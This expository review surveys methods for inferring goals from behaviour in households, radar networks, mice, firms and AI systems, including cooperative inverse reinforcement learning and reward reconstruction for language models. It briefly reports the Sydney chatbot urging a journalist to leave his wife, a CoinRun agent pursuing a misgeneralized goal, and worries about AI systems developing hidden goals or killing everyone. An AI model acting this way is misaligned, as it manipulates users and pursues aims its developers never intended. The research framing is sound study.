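The child allowance is a *distribution factor*, a variable that affects the members' bargaining power but not their tastes or total income. *Efficient Intra-household Allocations and Distribution Factors* (Bourguignon, Browning and Chiappori, 2006) shows what an observer can test and identify with such variables. With two of them, an observer can test whether the couple's choices are efficient without any change in prices. The allowance added 3 percentage points to wine and took 4 from meat. If a new divorce law then adds 1.5 points to wine, it must take 2 from meat, because it too affects spending only through the weight. If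 spending on meat rose instead, either the couple's choices would be inefficient or the law would have changed more than their bargaining power.

### Testing a list of purchases

Computing the Slutsky matrix requires a whole demand function, which the observer has to estimate. *The Collective Model of Household Consumption* (Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, 2007) gives conditions that use only a finite record of prices and quantities, as Afriat's conditions do for a single shopper. Its model also covers shared goods and members who care about each other's consumption.

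Any two weeks of a couple's purchases are compatible with each member having stable goals, because one member may have decided everything in the first week and the other everything in the second. Three weeks of purchases can be enough to rule this out. Suppose that each week a different one of milk, eggs and bread costs 3 while the other two cost 1, and the couple buys only one unit of the item that costs 3. Each week, they could have bought what they chose in the other two weeks for a total of 2.

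However the couple divided their purchases, in the milk week at least one of them could have afforded their share from either of the other weeks, with money left over. Otherwise the couple's joint spending could not have exceeded 2. The same is true of the egg week and the bread week. With three weeks and two people, one person must have been in this position at least twice, and so must have preferred their share in each of two weeks to their share in the other. A couple with consistent preferences could not have made these purchases. A family of three could have, if each member was in this position in a different week.

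For goods that the members divide among themselves, the general test looks for a division of every purchase under which each member satisfies Afriat's inequalities:

$$u_i^s\le u_i^t+\lambda_i^t\,p^t\cdot(q_i^s-q_i^t)\quad\text{for every member }i\text{ and all }s,t.$$

Here $q_i^t$ is what member $i$ received at time $t$, and these quantities must add up to the observed total across members. Both $\lambda_i^t$ and $q_i^t$ are unknown, so the inequalities contain products of unknowns and linear programming can't solve them. The standard remedy is to add a yes-or-no variable for each member and each pair of observations to indicate which purchase the member prefers. Three members and ten observations require 300 variables, which is manageable, but the number grows with the square of the number of observations.

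*Opening the Black Box of Intrahousehold Decision Making* (Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, 2009) extends the tests to special cases of the general model. Even where the members' preferences remain undetermined, the observer can often learn something about how they divide their income. If 15 per cent of a couple's spending goes on clothes that only she wears and 25 per cent on clothes that only he wears, her share lies between 15 and 75 per cent. Requiring each member's choices to be consistent can narrow the range. *Collective Household Consumption Behavior* (Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, 2012) derives bounds on income shares without assuming which goods the members use jointly, and applies its methods to Russian households.

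### Radars as a household

*Identifying Coordination in a Cognitive Radar Network* (Snow, Krishnamurthy and Sadler, 2022) applies the same inequalities to a problem in electronic warfare, in which several radars track an aircraft. The radars divide a limited amount of power, as a family divides its income. The aircraft's manoeuvres act like prices, because they change how much of the limit each kind of signal uses up. The pilot measures the radars' total output and part of each radar's own output to find out whether they divide the power efficiently, which Snow and colleagues call coordination.

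One simulation had three radars and ran for ten steps. The data passed the test when the radars maximised a weighted sum of their utilities, but passed in 5 of 100 runs when each radar's output was random.

The test easily rejects random output, but it can't distinguish a network from several competent radars that happen to be pointing at the same aircraft. Suppose each radar had its own fixed power supply and maximised its own utility, without contact with the others. Each would satisfy Afriat's inequalities separately, so the group would pass. Their use of power would even be efficient, because they would all face the same "prices", as shoppers in a market do.

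A stricter definition of coordination, in which the weights stay the same throughout, would help because the group would then act like one agent. *Statistical Detection of Coordination in a Cognitive Radar Network* (Snow and Krishnamurthy, 2023) and *Multi-Agent Inverse Learning for Sensor Networks* (Snow and Krishnamurthy, 2025) use this definition but keep the 2022 version's inequalities, which do not imply fixed weights. The couple in the previous section who bought only milk in his week and only bread in hers satisfies the inequalities, although no fixed weights could produce their purchases. The 2022 version, which lets the weights change at every step, states the result correctly.

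The 2023 paper also allows for noisy measurements. Its test computes how far the inequalities would have to be relaxed to fit the data, and rejects coordination if noise alone would rarely require that much relaxation. The pilot can choose how often the test will miss real coordination, but the test does not limit how often it will report coordination where there is none. In the simulations, the score in favour of coordination was higher for coordinating radars than for random ones, but it fell to zero as the noise disappeared. Snow and Krishnamurthy do not explain this drop. It would contradict their guarantee, so a likely cause is a small numerical error in the simulated outputs or the solver, which becomes large relative to the noise as the noise shrinks.

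Snow and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse RL for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination*, apply the approach to drones and defend efficiency as the "weakest possible useful notion of collective optimality". They also choose utilities that limit the worst-case error when the measurements are noisy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* considers a second meaning of coordination, a Nash equilibrium of a game with a concave potential. The two meanings conflict in the price game, where the equilibrium is inefficient for the firms. The efficiency test requires each firm's profit to depend only on its own price, which is true of neither firm, so a regulator could not use the test to find a cartel.

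### Several drives in one walker

A single animal or person may also have competing aims, whether or not each aim deserves to be called an agent. Rothkopf and Ballard (2013), in *Modular Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Visuomotor Behavior*, model someone walking along a path, who also has to avoid obstacles and reach certain targets. Each task has its own module, which sees only the part of the situation that concerns it. The value of a step is the sum of its values to the modules:

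$$Q(s,a)=\sum_m w_m\,Q_m(s_m,a).$$

The observer estimates the weights $w_m$ from the walker's route. In simulations, Rothkopf and Ballard obtained good estimates from modest amounts of data and could predict routes through new arrangements of obstacles and targets.

This depends on the observer already knowing what the modules are and that their values add up. Suppose a donkey stands at a fork with food worth 10 to the left and water worth 10 to the right, and can have only one of them. If each module expects to be in charge from the next step on, and the discount factor is 0.9, each values waiting at 0.9 × 10 = 9. Together they give waiting a score of 18, while either path scores 10, so the donkey stays where it is. An observer who assumes a single planner would have to conclude, wrongly, that the donkey values standing at the fork.

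Other methods assume that only one goal drives behaviour at a time. In 2011, Babes and colleagues sorted whole records by intention. Their method estimates how likely each record is to have come from each of several reward functions, refits each reward function to the records assigned to it, and repeats. It suits taxi trips in which each driver wants one thing throughout, but not a mouse that goes for a drink and then returns to its nest, because the mouse's goal changes within a single record.

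### What a mouse wants next

*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) compares several ways to let the reward change within a record. One earlier method lets the reward vary smoothly. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) uses distinct intentions, and the chance of switching depends only on the current one. A third, SWIRL, includes recent locations in the state, but tracking two locations in a maze with 127 places requires 16,129 states.

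Sheng and colleagues use a small recurrent neural network, which summarises everything the animal has done so far and gives each intention $k$ a weight $f_k$. The observer combines this with how well each intention explains the next action:

$$\Pr(k)=\frac{f_k\,\pi_k(a\mid s)}{\sum_j f_j\,\pi_j(a\mid s)}.$$

If the network gives "water" and "home" equal probability, and a left turn has probability 0.8 under "water" and 0.2 under "home", then observing a left turn raises the probability of "water" to 0.8. The method fits a separate reward function to each intention, weighting each action by these probabilities, then updates the network and repeats.

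Sheng and colleagues first tried this on a simulated agent that gives up on its goal when frustrated. Each time it meets a barrier, its chance of giving up rises by 15 percentage points, up to a maximum of 90%. Given 1,024 records, the new method recovered values close to the true ones for both the agent's aims. The method without memory predicted the actions almost as well but recovered the rewards less accurately, which is further evidence that good predictions don't guarantee an accurate inferred reward.

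The main test used recordings of ten thirsty mice that spent seven hours in a dark labyrinth, where they could drink at one place, at most once every 90 seconds. With three intentions, the method found one reward map that leads to the water, one that leads to the entrance and one with no clear destination, which Sheng and colleagues call exploration. On recordings not used for fitting, its log-likelihood was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. If these are averages per move in natural logarithms, the two methods typically gave the mouse's actual move probabilities of 52 and 48 per cent, respectively.

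Part of that lead may be an artefact. In the experiments on grids and mazes, the network's input at each step includes the current action, and its output helps to score that same action. Suppose the model has two intentions, one giving a left turn a probability of 90 per cent and the other giving a right turn the same probability. Because the turn is already in the network's input, the network can select the matching intention and score 0.9 at every step, even if the mouse turns at random. If Sheng and colleagues computed the reported scores this way, the scores do not measure how well the model predicts an action before it happens.

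The number of drives also depends partly on the researchers' choices. The fit kept improving as they added intentions, though little after the fourth, and they chose three because the task has two obvious goals and SWIRL's main results used three. On the mouse data they penalised frequent switching, which helps to produce long, tidy episodes. The same method divided recordings of a human-controlled robot arm into approaching, grasping, carrying and idling, which look more like stages of one plan than competing aims.

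*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) sensibly tests its method on simulated tasks with known rewards before applying it to mice. Its formula for changing rewards is practical only when the states are discrete, so for freely moving mice the paper describes patterns of behaviour without the same check on rewards.

A model in which a mouse's drives take turns could fit its behaviour perfectly and still be wrong. A mouse with one unchanging reward function, which values water when it is thirsty and home when it is tired, could make exactly the same moves. The observer doesn't see thirst or tiredness, so an apparent change of goal may be a change in a part of the state that the model omits.

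### Compromising or taking turns

The way the aims combine strongly affects what the observer can recover. Suppose Ann and Ben rent a different place every night, and Ann chooses it on 60 per cent of nights and Ben on the rest. They now sleep at kilometre 0 on Ann's nights and at kilometre 10 on Ben's. The average is still 4, but the observer can read both ideal points from the record. If she saw only the average, she could recover no more than before.

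Taking turns is inefficient for this couple because their weighted loss averages 48, compared with 24 if they always stay at kilometre 4. The household models therefore rule out the behaviour that the switching models assume. An observer who uses the wrong model can make serious mistakes. For example, if she assumes that a person's aims alternate and sees someone who always stays at kilometre 4, she will infer only one aim when there may be two.

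An experimenter can create the extra observation that researchers using household surveys have to wait for, by letting the mouse drink before it enters the labyrinth. Like the child allowance, this should reduce the weight of one drive without changing the goals of the others, and the drinking place is a "good" that is relevant to only that drive. If the three maps describe real drives, the mouse should spend less time on the route to the water and still take the same routes home. If its routes home also change, the drives in the model are not the ones that guide the mouse, however well they fit its earlier moves.

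## How can one tell at which level there is an agent?

An observer can fit a utility function to almost anything. A preference for being closer to the ground fits the behavior of a falling stone, and a preference for making exactly the moves he made fits the behavior of a losing chess player. Before asking what a firm wants, the observer therefore needs a way to tell whether the firm wants anything or only its managers do.

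The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that an observer may attribute desires to a system when doing so helps her predict it. He calls this approach the *intentional stance*. The observer treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do what serves those desires. If she takes the *physical stance* instead, she predicts the system's behaviour from the laws of physics and what it is made of.

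*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) contrasts a stone with a program that plays go. Newton's laws explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, while "it wants to reach the ground" does not. The go program may contain only a huge list of numbers that turns each position into a move, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well. The observer can also try to explain what the firm, its departments and each employee do by what they want, and this may work at more than one level.

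### A goal or a rule?

Orseau and colleagues turn this comparison into a calculation. A *device* follows a rule that maps what it senses to what it does. An *agent* has a goal and usually takes the best action for reaching it. The observer lists possible devices and possible agents, and works out the average probability that each list gives to the recorded behaviour, $M_d$ for devices and $M_a$ for agents. If she starts with even odds, then

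$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{record})=\frac{M_a}{M_a+M_d}.$$

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing four balloons. A device reacts only to the cell in front of it and its last move, while an agent wants to reach one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles, it was almost certainly a device. When it went straight to a balloon, the probability that it was an agent was 99.9 per cent. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the balloon was hard to reach. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. A device explained this better than an agent with a fixed goal, but an agent whose goal could change explained it far better than either.

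When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, the calculation gave a 92 per cent probability of a device. That figure means little, because giving each direction a probability of one quarter would have predicted the moves better than either list did. The calculation only compares two kinds of explanation, so it can favour one even when both are poor.

Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case between a device, which follows a rule, and an agent, which pursues a goal. Suppose it senses only whether the room is colder or warmer than the setting, and can only turn the heating on or off. There are then four possible rules and four simple goals: to keep the room near the setting, far from it, as hot as possible or as cold as possible. Each goal leads to a different rule, so if the observer gives all the rules and goals equal weight, the odds between device and agent stay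 even however long she watches.

A firm gives her more evidence. Suppose it faces 100 combinations of cost and demand and chooses among five prices, so that there are about $10^{70}$ possible rules. If she considers all the rules equally likely, each price has a one in five chance in a combination she has not seen before. The hypothesis that the firm maximises profit predicts a single price. If that prediction is correct in ten new combinations, the evidence favours the hypothesis by nearly ten million to one. Ten weeks of the same combination favour it by only five to one, because any rule that fits the first week predicts the other nine just as well.

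This advantage depends on keeping the list of goals short. If she considered 1,000 goals equally likely, she would have to divide the odds by up to 1,000. If she allowed a separate goal for every rule, such as "it wants to follow exactly this rule", the advantage would disappear.

### How much does a goal predict?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how well a given goal predicts a system's choices, instead of which goal fits them best. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, uses the familiar quantal response formula. For a single choice among $n$ actions, it is

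$$\max_\lambda\;\mathbb E\big[\ln \pi_\lambda(a\mid s)\big]+\ln n,$$

where $\pi_\lambda(a\mid s)$ is the probability of the action $a$ in situation $s$ for someone who pursues the goal with precision $\lambda$. The average is over the system's actual choices, and adding $\ln n$ compares the prediction with guessing at random.

In their example, cheese lies to the left or the right of a mouse. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores $\ln 2$, or 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that does so 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19. Doubling the value of the cheese changes neither score, because the best $\lambda$ is then half as large. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the reversed goal predicts its choices equally well. The measure therefore cannot show whether the losing chess player wants to win. A system scores zero for any goal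 that its choices cannot affect.

A reliable thermostat scores 0.69, the maximum, for keeping the room near its setting, and zero if someone disconnects the heater. The firm's scores can help show whose goal its prices serve. Suppose the low price always sells more units but brings in more profit only in slack weeks, which are half of all weeks. The firm charges the low price 90 per cent of the time in both slack and busy weeks. If the stakes are the same every week, the firm scores 0.37 for units and zero for profit. Its prices look as if they were set by the manager whose bonus depends on units, not by a firm that wants profit.

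Another explanation is that the firm charges the low price out of habit. MacDermott and colleagues compare a goal with random choice, so a shop that has never changed its price can get their top score for pursuing profit if that price happens to be the best one. Orseau and colleagues instead compare a goal with simple rules.

### Would it act differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that is just the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider. A firm would probably change its price if it knew that its customers had become more sensitive to price, which would make it an agent.

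In their version of the mouse example, the mouse chooses left or right but slips on the ice and goes the other way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right nine times in ten. The experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, lets the mouse learn over many trials, and checks whether it now heads left. She runs the same test with the ice. If she makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose, the mouse should aim away from the cheese.

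To separate goals from means, the experimenter then cuts a variable off from its usual effects and checks whether the system still responds to changes in how its actions affect that variable. Suppose she makes the manager's bonus independent of units sold. If he then stops responding to changes in how the price affects units sold, he wanted to sell them only for the bonus. The same test would show whether the woman who takes the lift wants anything there.

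By this test, an ordinary thermostat is not an agent. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn the cooler on when the room was cold. But if the designers had known about the cooler, they would have built the thermostat differently, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They treat a program trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because the training process adapts but the finished program usually does not.

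The firm can have the same structure. Suppose a new tax makes the low price unprofitable but leaves the manager's bonus unchanged. He keeps charging the low price, and for months nobody at the firm responds to the loss of profit. Then the board rewrites the bonus scheme, and he raises the price. If the observer watches for a few weeks, she finds a manager who wants his bonus. To find a firm that wants profit, she has to include the board and watch long enough for it to act, which in this case takes a year.

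Kenton and colleagues give a case in which the composite agent has a goal that neither of its members has. In a common design for learning programs, a *critic* rates each action by estimating the reward it will bring, and an *actor* uses the ratings to choose an action. In a detailed description, these are two agents. The actor's goal is a high rating from the critic, and the critic's goal is accurate ratings. If the observer leaves out the ratings and keeps only the action, its effects and the reward, she finds one agent whose goal is reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both descriptions as accurate.

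The answer depends on which variables the observer includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. If she leaves out the variable an agent ultimately cares about, the test will label one of that variable's causes as the goal. The test can also merge separate agents. When a person and a robot share a utility function, it assigns all their decisions to one agent, which Kenton and colleagues treat as an error to be fixed. The test would probably also count the traffic on Pigou's roads as an agent, since the traffic responds to changes in travel times, although it does not minimise the drivers' total time.

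The adaptation test requires experiments in which the system can learn about each change, so an outsider with only a record of prices cannot run it. Where the test is possible, it distinguishes a habit from a goal, which a high score for goal-directedness does not. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of "functional agency" on the same idea. The agency is called "functional" because passing the test requires no inner experience.

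### The case for a vertical game theory

When two levels pass such tests, the observer needs a way to describe how they affect each other. Kulveit sees a gap in the mathematics here and compares it to the one in the study of conflict before game theory. Generals, gamblers and moralists all understood something about threats and cooperation, but they had no common language for stating it precisely.

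Kulveit describes what he wants from such a language in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, an interview with Filan. His central example is a cult. The members follow its rules willingly, so their utility functions agree with the cult's, and nothing looks wrong if one compares only utilities. Yet the members seem to have lost some of their ability to act independently, and the cult has gained by it. Belonging to a healthy family, by contrast, gives each member more power to act. Kulveit wants a theory that can express this difference and eventually define what it means for a composite agent to be *kind* to its parts.

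Besides using the same type of object at every level, the theory should allow agents at different levels to have different beliefs. It should also allow an agent at one level to have goals about agents at another, as when a company wants its employees to be more loyal.

Existing theories each cover part of this. Social choice theory describes how voters' preferences produce a collective decision, but the result is usually not an agent that can want something from the voters. A market and its traders influence each other, but only through bids and prices, which leaves out advice, side deals and sabotage. Economists' household models let members' bargaining power change, but they do not represent the household as wanting to change its members.

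The gap matters to anyone helping a principal whose parts disagree. Suppose an assistant has to find a home for Ann, who wants kilometre 0, and Ben, who wants kilometre 10. It could follow their present compromise, give them an equal say, or persuade one of them to change their mind. It could describe any of these as doing what the couple wants. Kulveit thinks an individual poses the same problem, because one person can also have conflicting desires. Some people suppress most of their desires in a kind of internal dictatorship, and others look for a settlement that every part of them could accept. An assistant that simply makes a person more consistent may be helping one part suppress the others.

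Kulveit gives the example of Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, which told a journalist that his marriage was empty and that he should leave his wife. Most people saw this as a plain failure, but Kulveit points out that the journalist may have wanted a striking interview and that Microsoft had asked for an engaging chatbot, so the behaviour served some of the desires involved. This seems too generous a description of what the chatbot was doing, since nobody tested whether it would have behaved differently with a user who wanted a dull conversation. But the example shows how easily an observer can find some desire that an action served.

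### Pooling the members' preferences

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, offer a theory in which members and composite are the same type of object. Each agent is a probability distribution $P_i$ over outcomes, which represents both what it expects and what it favours. Its utility for an outcome is $\ln P_i$. The composite's distribution is the *logarithmic pool*

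$$P(o)\;\propto\;\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i},$$

where the weights $\beta_i$ sum to one. This is Harsanyi's weighted sum again, because the logarithm of the product is the weighted sum of the members' utilities.

A member gains by joining if its expected utility is higher under $P$ than under its own distribution. With $H$ for entropy, Lee and colleagues show that the gain equals

$$H(P_i)-H(P)-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,P_i).$$

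The last term measures how far the composite is from the member. So a member gains when the composite is more decided than the member by enough to outweigh this distance.

With two outcomes, no one can gain unless someone else loses. Suppose Ann gives the sea 80 per cent and the mountains 20, while Ben gives them 60 and 40. With equal weights, the pool gives the sea 71 per cent. Both favour the sea, so Ben gains because the pool gives it more than he does, and Ann loses because the pool gives it less than she does. If they had different favourites, the pool would move each of them towards the other's, and both would lose.

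A third outcome makes it possible for both to gain:

| | Mountains | Sea | Lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 19% | 1% | 80% |
| Ben | 1% | 19% | 80% |
| Logarithmic pool | 5% | 5% | 90% |

The pool gives little weight to anything that either of them strongly dislikes, so it favours the lake more than they do. Each agent's expected utility rises from −0.54 to −0.51. Lee and colleagues prove that such groups exist for any number of members when there are at least three outcomes, but that some sets of agents cannot form one under any positive weights.

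No such group exists if the composite takes a plain weighted average of its members' distributions, which is equivalent to picking at random which member decides. The average is at least as spread out as the members' distributions are on average, so the weighted sum of the members' gains cannot be positive.

In the table, Ann gains by joining only because the model assumes that, when alone, she chooses at random according to her own probabilities. If she always chose the lake, which has the highest utility for her, she would get −0.22 on her own, which is better than anything the pool offers her. Her gain comes from the composite making her more decided, which may not be what people mean by benefiting from a group.

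The observer can apply the theory again one level down by replacing a member with parts that pool to the same distribution, which leaves the composite unchanged. But a change that benefits the member may not benefit its parts. For example, a woman may benefit from joining a hard-working team while her desire for sleep does not. The theory can therefore describe at least one kind of conflict between levels precisely. However, the weights come from outside the model, and the model has no obvious way to express a company's wish to change its employees.

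It does not solve the inverse problem either, because any composite distribution can be split into any number of distinct members, as Lee and colleagues prove. Similarly, different couples could have settled at kilometre 4.

### Deliberate together or only separately

A commenter on Kulveit's post sketches a different test, for whether a group has *collective intent*. An observer can attribute intent to a decision if some combination of beliefs and utilities would make it the single best one available. Requiring a single best decision excludes the utility function that values everything equally.

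Suppose two players each toss a coin to choose heads or tails. Each may have intended to toss it. If a player wants to avoid being outguessed and believes that the other can foresee a deliberate choice but not a coin toss, then tossing is the single best option. As a pair, though, they have no opponent. The value of two tosses to the pair is the average of the values of the four possible results, so at least one result is as good for the pair as tossing, and tossing can't be its single best option. The players therefore have intent separately but not together. If each simply chose heads, they would also have intent together.

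The commenter calls this model extremely simplistic, and it excludes very little. Some utility function makes "both charge the low price" the single best joint decision, so two firms in a price war would have collective intent by this definition, as would a cartel. The definition would need to limit the permitted utility functions, as the short list of goals does in the comparison with devices.

### Objections

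Another commenter doubts that a single mind is a good example of an agent made of agents. The commenter argues that the idea is more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists and is of little use. AI systems built on large language models will have separate components, but these may not behave much like agents. Filan is also unsure whether the model describes human psychology well.

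Sceptics can fairly press this point using Kulveit's own definition of an agent. He calls something an agent when describing it by its goals is short and efficient, as in "the cat is chasing the mouse". A claim about parts of a mind should therefore predict something that a single set of goals does not, such as which choices change when one drive is satisfied. Lee and colleagues apply their theory to the "personas" of language models, and prove that if one persona's weight rises while the overall behaviour hardly changes, the weight of an opposed persona may have to rise as well. But they caution that the personas in the mathematics need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a real model.

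The word "hierarchical" has also drawn criticism. One commenter prefers "coalitional", because a hierarchy can have three layers that do three different things, while coalitions usually divide into smaller coalitions of the same kind. "Coalitional" seems to suit Kulveit's aim better, since he wants the same kind of object at every level, though it is less clear that the world is like that. Commenters also point out that mobs and companies are less like agents than people are, that groups form and dissolve all the time, and that in physics large systems often follow different rules from their parts. A graded measure, such as goal-directedness, can accommodate the first point. The others are reasons not to assume in advance that one theory will fit every level.

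Some alignment researchers think that the programme misses the hardest problem, which is how to build even one very capable AI that does what its makers intend and does not kill everyone. They think a theory of companies and their employees would not help an engineer do that. Kulveit replies that even the picture of one person and one AI is too simple, because the person's own desires conflict. He also doubts that the first very capable system will be powerful enough to determine what happens afterwards. He expects many people, companies, states and AI systems to share power, and worries that companies and states will treat people worse once they no longer depend on human work.

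This reply shows that success with a single AI would leave a serious question open, but it doesn't show that a vertical game theory would help anyone achieve that success. The theory's urgency depends largely on whether power ends up with one system or stays divided among many.

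## How are these methods used between people and AI systems?

An AI system meant to help someone has to work out what she wants, and its developers have to work out what the system is pursuing. Both the system and its developers have advantages over a regulator who has only a record of prices. The person can deliberately help the system understand her, and the developers can rerun the system under conditions they choose.

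### A person who teaches

A robot that watches a woman make coffee every morning could use ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to infer that she wants coffee. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes two problems with this approach. The first is that the robot might adopt her goal and try to get coffee for itself, but it is easy to make the robot's goal that she gets coffee. The harder problem is that the method assumes she acts as if the robot weren't there, so she would make coffee efficiently and not stop to show it where she keeps the spare beans.

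They therefore describe the situation as a game between a person and a robot with the same reward function. It depends on a parameter $\theta$, which only the person knows. Together they try to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\Big],$$

where $a^H_t$ is the person's action and $a^R_t$ the robot's. The robot starts with a probability for each possible $\theta$ and revises it as it watches. Since both players gain when the robot learns $\theta$, the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn.

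In their main example, a woman makes two items of office supplies and the robot then makes many more. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple $1-\theta$, and the robot initially considers every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely. It can make 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta=0.49$, so that she slightly prefers staples, and the robot assumes she is simply making what she likes best:

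| She makes | Worth to her | The robot then makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

An expert demonstration would be to make two staples, because they are worth the most at the time. But the robot would learn from this only that $\theta$ is below a half, so it would guess 0.25 and make only staples. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 but shows the robot that she likes the two items about equally, which gains her 4.1. In the equilibrium that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compute, she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55), and the robot interprets her choice with that rule in mind.

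They also tested teaching on a simulated grid. In one example, an expert demonstrator went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else, while a teaching demonstrator visited both rewarding places. Over 500 random reward functions, a robot that watched the teacher inferred the reward more accurately and collected more of it than one that watched the expert. It did best when it expected the demonstrator to make a moderate number of mistakes, because a robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing and one that expects perfection can't distinguish between rewards with the same best path.

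Solving the game exactly takes a lot of computation because a plan has to include a rule for what the person would do for every possible $\theta$. With five actions and ten possible values of $\theta$, there are $5^{10}$ (nearly ten million) such rules to consider at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces this work by an exponential factor, using the fact that the person already knows everything relevant. The method also allows for people who are not perfectly rational. In the larger problems this made solvable, the person still taught and the robot still benefited from treating her actions as lessons.

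The grid experiment used simulated people, and the teacher planned her route around the robot's learning algorithm. A real person may not know what the robot assumes. If she makes two staples at $\theta=0.49$ without thinking of the robot, a robot that assumes she is teaching it will rule out the true value. The robot also still needs a model of her mistakes. Without one, her behaviour fits almost any goal, as with the losing chess player.

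### Human values in a world model

Teaching takes time, and an AI system may already know a great deal about people. In 2022 three researchers proposed using that knowledge. Their hypothetical system has a *world model*, which predicts what will happen, and a separate search procedure, which picks the actions with the best predicted results. A good world model has to predict people too, including what they would do in situations that never arise. The researchers proposed finding a particular person in the world model, inferring her utility function from the policy they find there, and giving that function to the search procedure to maximise.

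They rate each candidate utility function $U$ by how well the person's policy $\pi$ serves it and by how simple it is:

$$P(U)\;\propto\;2^{\,g(\pi,U)}\times 2^{-K(U)}.$$

$K(U)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $U$. The first factor, $2^{g}$, is one divided by the probability that a random policy would serve $U$ at least as well. The formula therefore assumes that people are good at getting what they want. If the losing chess player still does better than nearly every random policy, the formula favours the conclusion that he wants to win.

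It is less reliable at ruling out the explanation that he wants to make exactly the moves he makes. Suppose he makes 20 yes-or-no choices, and one random policy in 1,024 would win as often as he does. If the goal of winning takes 5 bits to describe, it scores $1{,}024/2^5=32$. Only one policy in $2^{20}$ makes exactly his choices, so if listing them takes 20 bits, the goal of making them scores $2^{20}/2^{20}=1$. But if he chose by a habit that takes 12 bits to describe, the goal of following that habit scores $2^{20}/2^{12}=256$, the highest of the three. The researchers expected to need experiments to adjust the balance between success and simplicity.

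An earlier step is harder because nobody knows how to list the computations in a neural network's world model, pick out the one that represents a given person, and replace it with a random policy, as the formula requires. The world model may also contain chess programs and thermostats, which have simpler goals than people and are often better at achieving them. So the method needs a test of agency that works inside a network and a way to identify the person among the agents it finds.

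Even then, the simplest utility function that fits an inconsistent person might lead to recommendations she would reject. Parts of the system could also develop goals of their own during training. One of the researchers came to see this as the main problem, and another came to doubt that very capable AI would have this two-part design. The researchers had tried the formula only on a very small example.

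Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also want to keep the reward separate from the system that acts on it. They propose learning the reward from recorded expert behaviour alone, so that people can inspect and correct it before using it to train any system. Their score measures how closely a situation resembles those in the expert's record. It would rate the walker's detour highly whether he liked the places along it or took it out of habit, so people would have to add that distinction when they correct the reward.

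### The coin at the end of the level

Developers may not know what a trained system pursues, even though they chose the reward for its training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) describes an experiment with the video game CoinRun. An agent earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before.

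"Get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" required the same moves in every training level, so an observer with a perfect record of the training would have found both goals in the feasible set. More levels of the same kind would not have removed either goal. Levels with the coin elsewhere distinguish the two, but someone first has to suspect that the goals might differ.

### Reconstructing a language model's reward

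Many developers train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. They first build a reward model that scores answers roughly as people would, then train the language model to get high scores. An auditor who sees only the answers might try to reconstruct the scores.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) applied inverse reinforcement learning to two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They first trained both models to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, so they knew the true reward. Then they looked for a weighted sum of each model's internal features that scored non-toxic sentences produced after the training higher than toxic ones produced before it. On balanced test data, the inferred reward classified 84.15 per cent of sentences correctly with the smaller model and 88.52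 per cent with the larger. When the original training had gone badly, the smaller model's accuracy was 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

Many different rewards did about equally well. Joselowitz and colleagues saved 60 versions of the smaller model's inferred reward and compared eight of the good ones. Some mainly penalized toxic sentences, while others mainly rewarded clean ones. Part of this difference is harmless, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change any choice. But the gap between the scores of toxic and clean sentences does matter, because it determines how much usefulness a model would give up to avoid a toxic sentence.

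They also used the inferred rewards to train new models. These are the probabilities of a toxic answer on a standard set of prompts:

| Training | 70 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before toxicity training | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| With the true reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| With the inferred reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |

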